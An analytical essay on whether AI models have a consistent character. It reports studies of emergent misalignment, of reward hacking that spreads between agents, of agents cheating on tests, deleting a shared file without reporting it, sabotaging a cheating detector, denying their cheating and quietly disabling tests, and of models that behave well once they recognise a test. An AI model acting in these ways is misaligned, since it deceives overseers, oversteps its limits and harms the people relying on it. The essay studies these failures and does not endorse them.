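People who describe a model as honest or malicious expect the trait to show up in many situations. If "character" were only a label for separate habits, training that changed one habit should not change the others.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a small set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave no such answers. For example, when asked about humans and AI, the retrained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

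As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. This copy showed almost none of the hostility. The difference came from the apparent motive for writing the code, as if the model had learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people faulty programs.

Researchers at OpenAI later looked inside such models with sparse autoencoders and found a feature that responds strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it in a retrained model made such answers less common. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behaviour.

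In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in a more realistic setting. During reinforcement learning, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the automatic check instead of solving the problem, and then began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which cheating learned in training again led to more serious misconduct.

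This is good evidence that character is a variable developers can change, with effects far beyond the training examples. Retraining is not a clean intervention in Woodward's sense, because it alters many weights and could affect behaviour by several routes. Strengthening a single feature is a cleaner intervention, and the results support the same conclusion.

The evidence is much weaker on how exact such predictions can be. Describing Betley's retrained model as "malicious" is, in Meehl's terms, a weak theory. It correctly predicts that the model will give more hostile answers than the original, but not that the rate will be 20 per cent or which questions will produce them. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

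### Whether human concepts fit

Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides by the AI researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to think that a network would divide up the world as people do, although it might lack human categories such as "malicious". Wentworth defines an abstraction as a summary of whatever information about one part of the world matters far away from it. In a gas, collisions quickly scramble nearly everything about the individual molecules, so distant observers can use little except the amount of gas, its volume and its energy. That seems to hold for any observer, human or machine.

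A numerical example in the slides uses covariance, a measure of how quantities vary together. The strongest component is about 5,000 times as large as the second, which is about 600 times as large as the third, so one or two numbers would capture almost all of the relationship. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. If he is right, researchers should be able to find many familiar concepts inside a capable network.

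Networks with different designs often learn similar representations, but critics argue that the similarity may simply reflect people's choices about what to record, since most of these networks learned from photographs and texts that people made. The similarity is also clearest for simple features, such as the edges of objects in a picture, which are close to the mathematically best way to describe a small patch of an image. There is less evidence of it for complicated concepts. Critics add that even for a gas, the right summary depends on the scale of measurement and on what someone wants to predict.

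The critics' own explanation is a reason to expect human concepts in language models. These models learn from human writing, in which people constantly use words like "honest" and "spiteful" to predict one another's behaviour. The case is weaker for habits that come from reinforcement learning, which can reward a strategy that no one has described.

A model's concept can also match ours in familiar cases and differ in others, as GPT-3.5's concept of belief did when the bag was made transparent. For example, a model might count a misleading omission as honest, and we would notice only when an omission mattered.

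### Measuring how often agents cheat

People can also describe a model's character with a number. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary work. According to Faisal, the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

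| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

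The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are less reliable. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate on such tasks could be close to the measured rate for Gemini 4 Neon.

An average like this is little help in predicting a particular case. A model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs might have a 4 per cent chance of cheating in every scenario, or it might always cheat in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Knowing the scenario would let someone predict the model's behaviour perfectly in the second case, but would not help in the first. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which should help to tell such models apart.

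Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about situations where more is at stake. The training experiments give this view some support, but how much the same model cheats can vary greatly with the circumstances.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and checked all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, models cheated in 33.0 per cent of attempts, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more when they were instructed not to.

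An agent's teammates can affect its behaviour even more than its instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent copied the cheat if it had been accepted. On a new problem with no cheating in view, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not. A company that tests one agent by itself could therefore badly underestimate how much a team of agents will cheat.

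The measured rate of cheating also depends on who measures it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its cheating figures show what its detection tool found and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the records it examined from one set of cybersecurity tasks. In his study, 37.1 per cent of successful attempts under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The two figures come from different models and conditions and count different things. Any cheating that goes undetected makes a model look better than it is.

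### Rare failures

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A rate below that limit could still mean up to about 30,000 failures in ten million uses.

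Ruling out rarer failures takes many more tests. The testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure to be equally confident that the model would fail no more than once in ten million uses on average.

A known failure rate predicts totals well, as in Mill's remark about large groups. If each use had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of failing, the number of failures in ten million uses would usually be within a few hundred of 30,000, although nobody could say which uses would fail. But copies of a model have the same weights, so their failures need not be independent. If a phrase triggers a fault in one copy, it will probably trigger it in all of them, and a popular website that contains the phrase could cause thousands of failures in a day. Failures can also spread between agents. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared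 with 2 per cent of the others.

### Tests and stated reasons

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it misbehaves in 8 per cent of real cases. If it does the same in tests, it has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving. If it recognises every test and behaves well, it will pass any number of them. Researchers then have to make the tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognises them, as they have done with steering and with natural language autoencoders.

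Asking a model what it did does not reliably avoid the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute asked five leading models what they had done in tests of their cybersecurity skills. All five had cheated, and most would not admit it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can read it. This reasoning is often the easiest explanation to understand, because it is already in words and is about the case at hand. But a model can write one thing and do another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a study of 8,600 real programming sessions. About 2 per cent contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test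 and then quietly disabled it.

Anyone who took that reasoning at face value would have predicted the opposite of what happened. The reasoning was still useful, because it showed that the agent was considering the act, and a monitor could have checked whether the test was still running. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) indicates that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models will do.
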